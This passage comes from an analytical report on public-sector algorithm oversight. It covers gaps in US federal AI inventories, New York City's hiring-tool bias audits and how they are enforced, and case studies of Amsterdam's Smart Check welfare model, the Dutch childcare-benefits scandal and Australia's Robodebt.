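| Neither | 13 | 44 | 902 | 86 | 1,045 |

Of the 272 uses in the top row, 44 (16%) were not classed as high-impact in 2025, so their agencies no longer had to report on impact assessments, monitoring or appeals. Agencies had to give a written reason for 16 of the 44 but not for the other 28, and they gave none for 18 of those 28. The required reasons were often generic. Across the whole 2025 inventory, there were only 69 different texts among 109 such reasons, and the Department of Justice used the same sentence for all 32 of its entries.

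Agencies reported established training for the staff who operate only 18.1% of deployed high-impact uses, or about 41 of 227, judging by the published percentages. That figure depends heavily on the Department of Veterans Affairs, which apparently had 94 of the 227 uses and left the question blank for all of them. Without that department, the share is 31%. If all 94 of its uses had established training, the overall share would be 59%. The Justice Department reported that training was in progress for all of its uses, so missing answers from that department don't explain the rest of the shortfall.

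The questions also changed between years. In 2024, agencies with rights- or safety-impacting uses had to describe how they looked for differences in performance between demographic groups. The 2025 questionnaire dropped that question, along with one about whether the AI could act without direct human involvement. The latest inventory therefore doesn't show whether an agency has ever split its error rates by group.

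The answers may also be wrong. Das and colleagues report that in 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of the 20 inventories it reviewed. GAO later recommended that the Department of Homeland Security check the accuracy of its entries, and the department agreed.

Canada's federal AI Register has similar gaps. In an earlier study, Das and others found that it emphasises technical capabilities and efficiency but leaves staff training, human judgement and uncertainty largely unexplained. The register is separate from the impact assessments that Canadian departments must publish, so the study doesn't show how accurately departments complete those assessments.

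### The deadline of 3 April 2026

By 3 April 2026, agencies had to apply the minimum practices in memorandum M-25-21 to their high-impact uses or stop using them. For FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, reporters at the government technology news site contacted 28 agencies and checked their inventories. The results varied widely:

| Agency | Situation shortly after the deadline |
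|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in nine compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses; retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment |
| Labor | Reported full compliance; listed one high-impact use |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed monitoring still in development and no completed independent review |
| State | Retired one high-impact pilot; gave no information on appeals for its other two high-impact uses |
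| Energy | Changed its two deployed high-impact uses to "not high-impact" |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Changed a records management system to "not high-impact"; its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet all the requirements |
| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | No updated inventory and no reply |

Veterans Affairs made the largest visible change. Readers could now see an answer about each required practice for its 90 uses, which include software that helps clinicians review colonoscopies and breast exams. But a completed field doesn't show when the department did the work or how well. Staff may have assessed these systems long before and not entered the results, or they may have rushed through 90 assessments in the last few weeks. Dated copies of the assessments would show which happened. The central file that Das and colleagues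 downloaded in April still contained the blanks, so their training figure probably understates the department's current position.

Homeland Security had been working through a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days when FedScoop's survey appeared, and it updated its inventory in July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found that the department had filled in most of the missing sections for its high-impact uses but had also removed some information. Customs and Border Protection lowered the classification of an identity tool for travellers without giving a reason, and deleted its earlier answers about risk management. Immigration and Customs Enforcement moved a licence plate reader, in operation since September 2025, back to "pilot", which can exempt it from the minimum practices. The agency also deleted the reader's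 safeguard fields, which had all been marked "in-progress".

Other changes made the record more complete. The department gave a reason for lowering the classification of a visa database, and raised the classification of a security screening tool to high-impact. It also disclosed that a translation tool for immigration interviews, previously listed as not yet deployed, had been running since June 2025. The public record had therefore been wrong about a high-impact system for a year, and a reader looking for missing assessments would not have known to check that tool.

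### What New York City's bias audits calculate

Local Law 144 bars employers and employment agencies in New York City from using certain automated hiring and promotion tools without a recent bias audit and notices to candidates. An independent auditor must repeat the audit every year, and the employer must post a summary online. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, says enforcement began on 5 July 2023.

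*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) uses an example to explain how impact ratios are calculated. If 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women, the selection rates are 50% and 40%. Dividing each rate by the highest one gives impact ratios of 1 for men and 0.8 for women. The auditor does the same for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations of race and sex. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer with a ratio of 0.3 complies if it publishes the figure. The audit also doesn't test whether the tool picks people who can do the job.

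If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can hide a large difference in who gets interviewed. Suppose 50 of the 100 men and 50 of the 100 women score above the median, which gives a ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20, of whom 16 are men and 4 are women, the ratio of women's to men's interview rates is 0.25.

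Missing data can also change the impact ratio. Suppose another 50 applicants in the first example did not state their sex. If all of them were women whom the tool rejected, the women's selection rate would be 40 out of 150, or 27%, and the ratio would fall to 0.53. If all were women whom the tool advanced, women would have the higher rate. Gerchick and colleagues found 116 audits published by November 2024, and 83% of them lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Where audits gave the number missing, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case, which is unlikely because it assigns all the missing applicants to one group. The figure fell to 28% when the researchers spread the missing applicants across groups in the same proportions as the other applicants.

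Auditors may use test data when an employer has too few real applicants. At least one audit used randomly generated scores for fake applicants. Such scores will come out roughly equal for every group however biased the tool is, so the audit met a requirement without testing the tool for bias.

### Employers that posted nothing

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for audits as job seekers would. In October and November 2023, the students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask about anything the students had missed. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, and only 11 employers had posted both.

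The study does not show that 95% of employers broke the law. Some employers may not use such tools. Others may have decided that the law doesn't cover theirs, may never have heard of it, or may still be looking for an auditor. An employer may also have kept its audit private, emailed its notices or posted them where they are hard to find. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count the employers that complied but not those that should have. Of the 26 employers that answered the email, 23 replied that the law did not apply to them. One company said it had stopped using its tools for jobs in New York City. The law may have caused that change, but a count of published audits would not include it.

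The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell University students, so it provides little evidence about shops or restaurants. It also covers only the first months of enforcement. More than a year later, Gerchick and colleagues had found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

The three readings of a missing record call for different responses:

| Reading | Example | How to check | Response |
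|---|---|---|---|
| Not done | NASA had not completed its independent review | Ask for the dated report | Do the work or stop using the system |
| Not required | An employer uses no automated tool | Inspect the tool and how staff use it | None, if the classification is right |
| Not published | An employer pays for an audit and keeps it private | Require the employer to hand it over | Publish it |

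A companion study offers some evidence for the third reading. Several auditors told researchers that clients had paid for audits of tools the law covers and then declined to post the audits. An employer has a reason to withhold an audit that shows a low impact ratio, because it could help someone sue the employer under federal discrimination law, where the damages may far exceed the city's fines.

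This may explain why the audits that Wright and colleagues found looked so good. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, whereas Gerchick and colleagues report that 53% of audits had at least one ratio that low. The two results are closer than they seem, because the first counts ratios and the second counts audits. Wright and colleagues' ratios came from 13 reports, and the nine low ones could have been spread over nine of them.

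### What happened when auditors checked the enforcement

New York's State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law, Local Law 144, from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". A summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), reports that the city's information line misrouted 75% of the Comptroller's test calls about hiring tools. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

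The city had reviewed the audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving matters such as the auditor's independence, the data and the public posting. All 32 companies had published an audit, so the review did not cover companies that had posted nothing, where the most serious violations might be.

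The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources led it to rely mainly on complaints. But a low number of complaints can indicate few violations only if complaints reach the department. The department accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including those for better handling of complaints and closer review of audits. It declined to study why it receives so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints. Timko and Schmidt's employer, DCI Consulting, sells these bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement, but their account of the main findings agrees with the law firm's.

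The Comptroller has also looked at government's own use of AI. *New York state needs better oversight* (2025) reports that state agencies lacked specific procedures for testing the accuracy and fairness of their AI systems. One agency had never tested the accuracy of the voice recognition software it used to confirm people's identities. This is direct evidence that the testing was not done, unlike an empty field in an inventory. It also shows why a general policy is not enough, since the state's recently updated rules already required agencies to assess risks and check performance.

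A state follow-up in August 2026 found that New York City relies on its agencies to report which tools they use and leaves risk assessment voluntary. A city spokesperson told City & State (2026) that the latest annual report had documented a record number of tools. A longer list is useful, but it doesn't show how many tools are missing from it or how many of the listed tools have been tested.

### When a low classification saves work

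A high-impact label comes with seven minimum practices and a longer public record, while a lower label comes with a short explanation at most. Staff who are unsure how to classify a system therefore have a reason to choose the lower label, even if nobody intends to evade the rules.

Local Law 144 creates a similar incentive. A hiring tool can fall under the law because its score counts for more than any other criterion. An employer that weights the score at 34% and two interviews at 33% each needs an audit. If it weights all three equally, it may not need one, although hardly any applicant would notice the difference.

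In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, told agencies that most uses of AI to evaluate applicants are not high-impact. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports the office's reasoning that if an official independently reviews the data and logic behind an AI recommendation before adopting it, that review becomes the basis for the decision. The office's chief information officer, Adam Starr, said "overly cautious" agencies had been treating every use of AI in hiring as high-impact. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology welcomed the clearer instructions but objected that a tool can strongly influence a decision without making it.

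The office's caution is reasonable, because an agency that must complete an impact assessment for software that drafts job advertisements has less time to assess the tools that matter. But the argument about independent review works only if someone reviews everyone the tool affects. Suppose a tool ranks 500 applicants and an official carefully reads the top 20 files. The official has made an independent decision about those 20, but the ranking alone determined the outcome for the other 480. Under a strict reading of the office's condition, the tool would be high-impact, but an agency could easily describe the careful review of the 20 and leave out the 480.

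The same disagreement arose over a system much like the invented benefits model. The Small Business Administration was piloting software to detect fraud in pandemic relief loans but had not listed the pilot in its inventory. Its managers said the use was not high-impact, even though the model could flag loans as fraudulent. The agency's inspector general disagreed, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). Both sides could cite M-25-21, whose presumption that fraud detection is high-impact depends on the principal-basis test. The agency accepted a recommendation to create a process for identifying high-impact uses. Before that, its public inventory listed no high-impact uses and gave no sign that any assessments were missing.

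There are also innocent explanations for a lower classification:

- The rules changed, so agencies had to reconsider their earlier labels.
- The first label was too cautious. Energy's two reclassified uses were Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365, and a general office assistant is not an obvious threat to anyone's rights.
- The use became narrower. A tool that once ranked cases may now only search documents.
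- Different people judged the same tool differently. PATTERN, which scores prisoners' risk of reoffending, appears twice in the 2025 inventory. One part of the Justice Department labelled it high-impact and another did not.

Inconsistent judgement alone probably doesn't explain the overall movement that Das and colleagues found. If labels had changed at random, about as many uses should have entered the high-impact category as left it, but 44 left and 13 entered. Agencies' wish to avoid work can't be the whole explanation either, because the higher label also carried duties under the 2024 rules, and agencies kept 84% of the uses that had it in 2024 in the top category. The second row of the table also includes 44 uses that needed no explanation in 2024 but were labelled "presumed high-impact" in 2025, which requires one. The inventories show that labels moved down more often than up, but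 not how many agencies were trying to avoid their duties.

Das and colleagues recommend that agencies explain every move into or out of the high-impact category, keep earlier answers visible, and distinguish in the public files between unanswered questions and those that no longer apply. These changes would take little effort and would help readers tell the three kinds of gap apart. But requiring an explanation is a weak check by itself, as the Justice Department's 32 identical sentences show.

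An inspector general could make a stronger check by drawing a random sample of uses with the lower label and classifying them without seeing the agency's reasons. Suppose an agency has 300 such uses, and the inspector examines 60 and finds that six meet the definition of high-impact. The agency then probably has about 30 wrongly labelled uses, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10 to 50. This would catch low labels that never changed, which a comparison between years can't detect. It would still miss systems the agency left off the list, like the loan fraud pilot, so the inspector would also have to search contracts and software records.

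Wright and colleagues instead suggest reducing employers' discretion by having a law on hiring tools cover any system that scores or ranks job seekers, however much weight the employer says it gives the result. Employers could no longer avoid an audit by changing a weight from 34% to 33%. But the law would also cover tools that barely affect anyone. A legislature could address that by requiring a short public entry for every scoring tool and a full audit only for those that determine whose application a person reads.

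## Case reports of systems stopped or left running

An inspector or auditor who finds a bad system still needs somebody with the power to stop it. Amsterdam dropped a welfare model after a short live trial. The Dutch childcare-benefits model and Australia's Robodebt scheme each ran for years while the authorities demanded money from people who did not owe it.

### What Amsterdam wanted from Smart Check

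Amsterdam's Smart Check was a real system much like the invented fraud model. When someone in the city applies for welfare, a caseworker decides whether to pass the application to investigators, who can request bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening.

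Amsterdam wanted fewer investigations, with more of them finding real errors. It projected that the model would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) explains that people can end up in debt because they have to pay back any excess assistance they receive.

The team took more precautions than most:

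- The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits. The team left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes.
- It chose a type of model whose scores staff can trace back to those facts.
- It completed assessments of the effects on data protection and human rights. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project.
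- Three employees stood between a flag and a decision, according to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's own public entry. One checked whether the case deserved an investigation, another investigated, and a third decided.

The training data were a weak point. The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations, more than half of them labelled "investigation worthy". In ordinary work, caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The city also admitted that the label depended on subjective judgement.

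### The clients' objections

City staff presented the plan in autumn 2021 to the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body that includes benefit recipients and their advocates. After the council gave feedback, the city cut the number of variables and removed age. But the members were still not persuaded after two more meetings, and in March 2022 they wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". They argued that using an algorithm on everyone was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

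The project's manager, Paul de Koning, thought there was "too much emotion" in the group. That is a poor answer to an argument about proportion. He could have given a better one by pointing out that Smart Check looked for applications with major errors, which outnumbered the fraudulent 3%, and that caseworkers already screened everyone.

The city went ahead with the project even though the council wanted it stopped. A summary of Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) says the council "provided valuable input" on the design. This is true, but it's an odd description because it leaves out the council's opposition.

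### Bias found and corrected before the pilot

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality than Dutch nationals, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

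The 30% depends on the measure. The city counted wrongly flagged people as a share of everyone in their group, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Lighthouse Reports published other measures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% | 1.53 |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% | 1.29 |
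| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% | 1.70 |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% | 0.84 |

The gap looks much smaller on the city's measure than on the false positive rate. The two measures differ because about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants had something worth investigating, compared with 47% of the Dutch applicants (both percentages are calculated from these figures). Both are far above the 7% that caseworkers flagged, so the people in this comparison probably did not resemble the city's usual applicants.

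The city ran the same bias test on its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the team changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among the other cases, it did the reverse. The retrained model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of both groups, and in internal tests it was 20% better than caseworkers at picking applications that deserved scrutiny.

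However, the team had corrected only for nationality. The gap between men and women remained, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. The share of flags that were wrong also became more unequal between nationalities, as expected when base rates differ.

### The live pilot and the decision to stop

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation.

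| | First model, in tests | Corrected model, in tests | Corrected model, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Non-Dutch 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged | Almost equal | Dutch more likely to be wrongly flagged |
| Sex | Men 14% more likely | Men still more likely | Women 22% more likely |
| Usefulness | More bias against vulnerable groups than caseworkers | 20% better than caseworkers | More investigations, and about as likely as caseworkers to find errors |

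Lighthouse Reports suggests that the cut-off was too low. More than half of the training cases were worth investigating, so errors were far more common in the training data than in the population the model was used on. A higher cut-off would have reduced the number of flags, but the low cut-off doesn't explain why the bias reversed.

The accounts of the pilot also conflict. The joint article describes a human reviewing each application alongside the model, whereas the Lighthouse methodology describes the model as fully replacing the caseworkers' screening, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications. If the Lighthouse account is right, the conclusion that the model was "no better than caseworkers" comes from comparing different sets of applications, and the mix of applicants may have differed. The city's register dates the pilot from April to July, while Lighthouse dates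 it from June to August.

De Koning and others wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, who was responsible for social affairs in the city government, told the city council that he had decided to stop the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

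Amsterdam then went back to relying on caseworkers, whose bias it had measured but not corrected. Council members had asked years earlier how the city prevents bias in handling welfare applications, and the municipality responded in a letter (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2020). The city has promised a report on human bias but has postponed it several times.

### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

Amsterdam was cautious in large part because of a national disaster. The Dutch tax authority, which pays parents an allowance towards childcare, used an algorithm to build risk profiles and decide whose claims to check for fraud. According to the Pulitzer Center article, over six years the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Many fell into debt, and some into poverty.

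The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that the model had used applicants' nationality as a risk indicator and that this was discriminatory. Either nobody asked the question about bias or the answer didn't change the model. The number of victims doesn't measure the model's error rate, because the model only helped choose whom to check. Officials then demanded that parents repay a whole year's allowance over minor mistakes, such as a missing signature. A fairer model would have spread these demands more evenly, but they would have been just as harsh.

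Officials were warned in 2017, when the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of several hundred parents and a legal adviser inside the tax authority wrote that the authority had acted unlawfully and should compensate them. The authority did not do so then. Parents, their lawyers, journalists and members of parliament kept pressing the issue, and it became a public scandal in 2019. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned the following month.

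### Robodebt

Robodebt estimated income using a simple rule, not machine learning. It is a useful case because a simple calculation can fail an assessment as badly as a complex model.

Australian law bases benefits on what a person earns in each fortnight. Robodebt took the income that employers had reported to the tax office, often for a whole year, and spread it evenly over the fortnights. Suppose someone earned $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, lost the job, and correctly claimed benefits for the other 13 fortnights. Averaging gives them an income of $500 in every fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above $100 a fortnight (a rule invented for this example), the system calculates an overpayment of $200 for each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. They get a bill for $2,600, plus a 10% penalty, although they owe nothing.

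The recipient had to prove the estimate wrong, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier. Officers had previously reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year by hand. The new scheme targeted 866,857 possible overpayments from three years, according to the royal commission's overview in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

Government staff questioned the system's fitness for purpose before launch. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law, and policy staff warned that debts calculated this way might be wrong. In February 2015, ministers were told in a briefing that the law would have to change. Weeks later, Cabinet approved a proposal that did not mention averaging and said no legislation was needed.

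The Department of Human Services, which developed and ran the scheme, also had monitoring data. In its 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact after receiving a letter, so it could have expected the system to average the incomes of most of those who did not respond. It launched the full online version in September 2016 without properly evaluating the pilots, and deliberately left its compliance division's phone number off the letters. It had not consulted any outside welfare groups about how the scheme would affect people.

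By the end of 2016 the scheme faced heavy public criticism, and the department paused it in January 2017. In April, the Commonwealth Ombudsman determined that the scheme complied with legislative and policy requirements, and it resumed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation, and that another had misled colleagues preparing the Cabinet submission. The Commission did not refer either official for prosecution, because key admissions would not be admissible in court.

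In June 2017, a Senate committee recommended that the government put the Robodebt scheme on hold, according to Victoria Legal Aid. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that tribunals had also rejected income averaging in many individual cases, but the department kept using it. In February 2019, a woman represented by Victoria Legal Aid challenged her debt in the Federal Court. That September, the Solicitor-General advised that aspects of averaging did not comply with the law. The government stopped raising debts based solely on averages in November.

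Robodebt wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, The New Daily (2023) reported. Mortgage Business reported that the scheme had raised $1.73 billion in debts, whether or not people paid them. Mothers told the royal commission that their children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

### Who could say no

| | Smart Check | Childcare benefits | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|---|
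| Who could stop it | The official in charge of social affairs | Senior tax officials and ministers | Senior officials, ministers and Cabinet |
| Evidence available to them | Results of the live pilot | The Ombudsman's criticism and an internal legal warning | Legal advice, which the Cabinet proposal left out; later, public criticism and tribunal rulings |
| How long the harm continued | Three or four months of live checks | About six years | More than four years |
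| What stopped it | The pilot results and the prospect of criticism | Public exposure and pressure from parliament | A court challenge and the Solicitor-General's advice |

All three governments had evidence of a problem. In Amsterdam, a team that had agreed beforehand to judge the pilot on bias and effectiveness passed the evidence to someone who could stop the model. In Australia, officials removed the decisive fact from the proposal before it reached Cabinet. The Ombudsman then reviewed the scheme but relied on an official who was giving misleading information, and the scheme ran for another two and a half years.

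Stopping also cost the three governments very different amounts. Amsterdam would have given up a projected €2.4 million a year. The Australian government had announced a package worth $1.7 billion over five years, with most of the savings coming from Robodebt, so an official who raised the legal problem would have been creating a budget shortfall.

To protect the flow of evidence, the *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommends attaching any legal advice on the need for legislation to the proposal that ministers see, and giving officials a duty to help the Ombudsman. The anti-corruption commission reports that the government has since implemented the recommendations on the budget process and on responses to the Ombudsman. The royal commission also wanted the government to consider a body with power to audit automated decisions for fairness and usability. Such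 a body would help most when officials' own account can't be trusted, as with Robodebt.

### Three readings of Amsterdam

People who followed Smart Check closely disagree about what its failure means. One view is that assessment worked, because the city tested a system, found that it fell short and dropped it before it harmed many people. This is true only if the findings caused the decision and the caseworkers are no worse than the model. The first condition seems to hold, although Groot Wassink also mentioned the criticism he would have faced. An official in a country without a recent scandal might have given de Koning his 12 months.

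The second condition is less certain. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, called stopping "a decision to go back to the analog process", with its own bias. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agreed that the old process discriminated, and said her group had always maintained this, but did not see it as a reason to automate the process.

Even if the assessment as a whole worked, its written part did not reveal the problem. The impact assessments, outside reviews and bias test were all favourable to the model, and the problem appeared only in the live pilot.

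Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, draws the harsher conclusion that no technical adjustment could make the system fair. The pilot supports this only if it failed for reasons that better labels, a better cut-off or more data could not fix. The side effects on parents count in his favour, as does his warning that equal treatment of migrants overall could still hide unfair treatment of migrant women. But caseworkers face the same conflicts between groups. Smart Check also assessed applications that staff could verify, so the argument against predicting people's futures applies to it only in part. One city's attempt, with one method and 3,400 old cases, can't show that nobody could do better.

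De Zwart also objects on moral grounds, which no pilot could refute, that a city should not profile people who need its help, however accurately. Many of those people seem to agree. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes a study in which a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly increased benefit recipients' trust in AI and did not change their basic rejection of it.

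The remaining possibility is that the pilot was too small to tell. That would be true only if the reversed bias could be due to chance or to a fault the team could fix. Suppose men and women each sent in 800 of the 1,600 applications, and the model wrongly flagged 160 people. If it wrongly flagged 22% more women than men, that would be about 88 women and 72 men, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large nearly one time in five. A 22% gap would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if the model had wrongly flagged about 310 people or more. At the pilot's pace, another year would have brought in roughly 5,000 to 6,400 applications, probably enough to settle the question even at a rate of 160 false flags per 1,600 applications.

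It is reasonable to doubt the gap between women and men, but the evidence against the model's usefulness is harder to dismiss, since the city had promised fewer investigations and got more. A higher cut-off might have fixed that, but the team would have needed new data to show it. The city could have collected those data without harming anyone by scoring applications in the background while caseworkers made the decisions. It was right to stop using the model on real people, but it gave up the chance to learn whether the bias was real and whether its caseworkers were any better.

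### The cases nobody hears about

Case reports can't show how often assessment fails or succeeds, because scandals are overrepresented in them. A scandal can bring an inquiry with powers to demand documents, while a system that works, or one that an office quietly drops, rarely gets a report. Suppose that out of 1,000 systems, 50 cause a scandal, 150 end quietly and 800 run without serious trouble. If researchers write about 80% of the scandals, 4% of the quiet endings and 1% of the rest, 40 of the 54 case reports will be about scandals. That is 74% of the reports, although only 5% of the systems caused a scandal.

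The quality of the evidence varies too. The Robodebt commission obtained more than 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses. Privacy law prevented Amsterdam from sharing individual records, so Lighthouse had to send its tests to city staff, who ran them on the real data and returned totals. The city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results. Lighthouse saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers, but it could not check them against individual cases.

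Even that access was unusually good. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says that other agencies stonewalled similar requests for months or years. Amsterdam, then confident that its model was fair, agreed immediately. Agencies with something to hide have less reason to cooperate, so the best-documented projects may have been run more carefully than most.

Public registers could fill part of this gap, but so far they do so poorly. Open State (2024), a Dutch transparency group, found that ministries had published only 4% of the algorithms in the national register. Amsterdam's entry for Smart Check lists the model as out of use since September 2023, but still describes it as fairer than the existing process on almost every sensitive characteristic and better than staff at choosing which applications to investigate. The entry gives no pilot results and no reason for stopping, so an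 official in another city reading it could reasonably conclude that the idea was worth copying.
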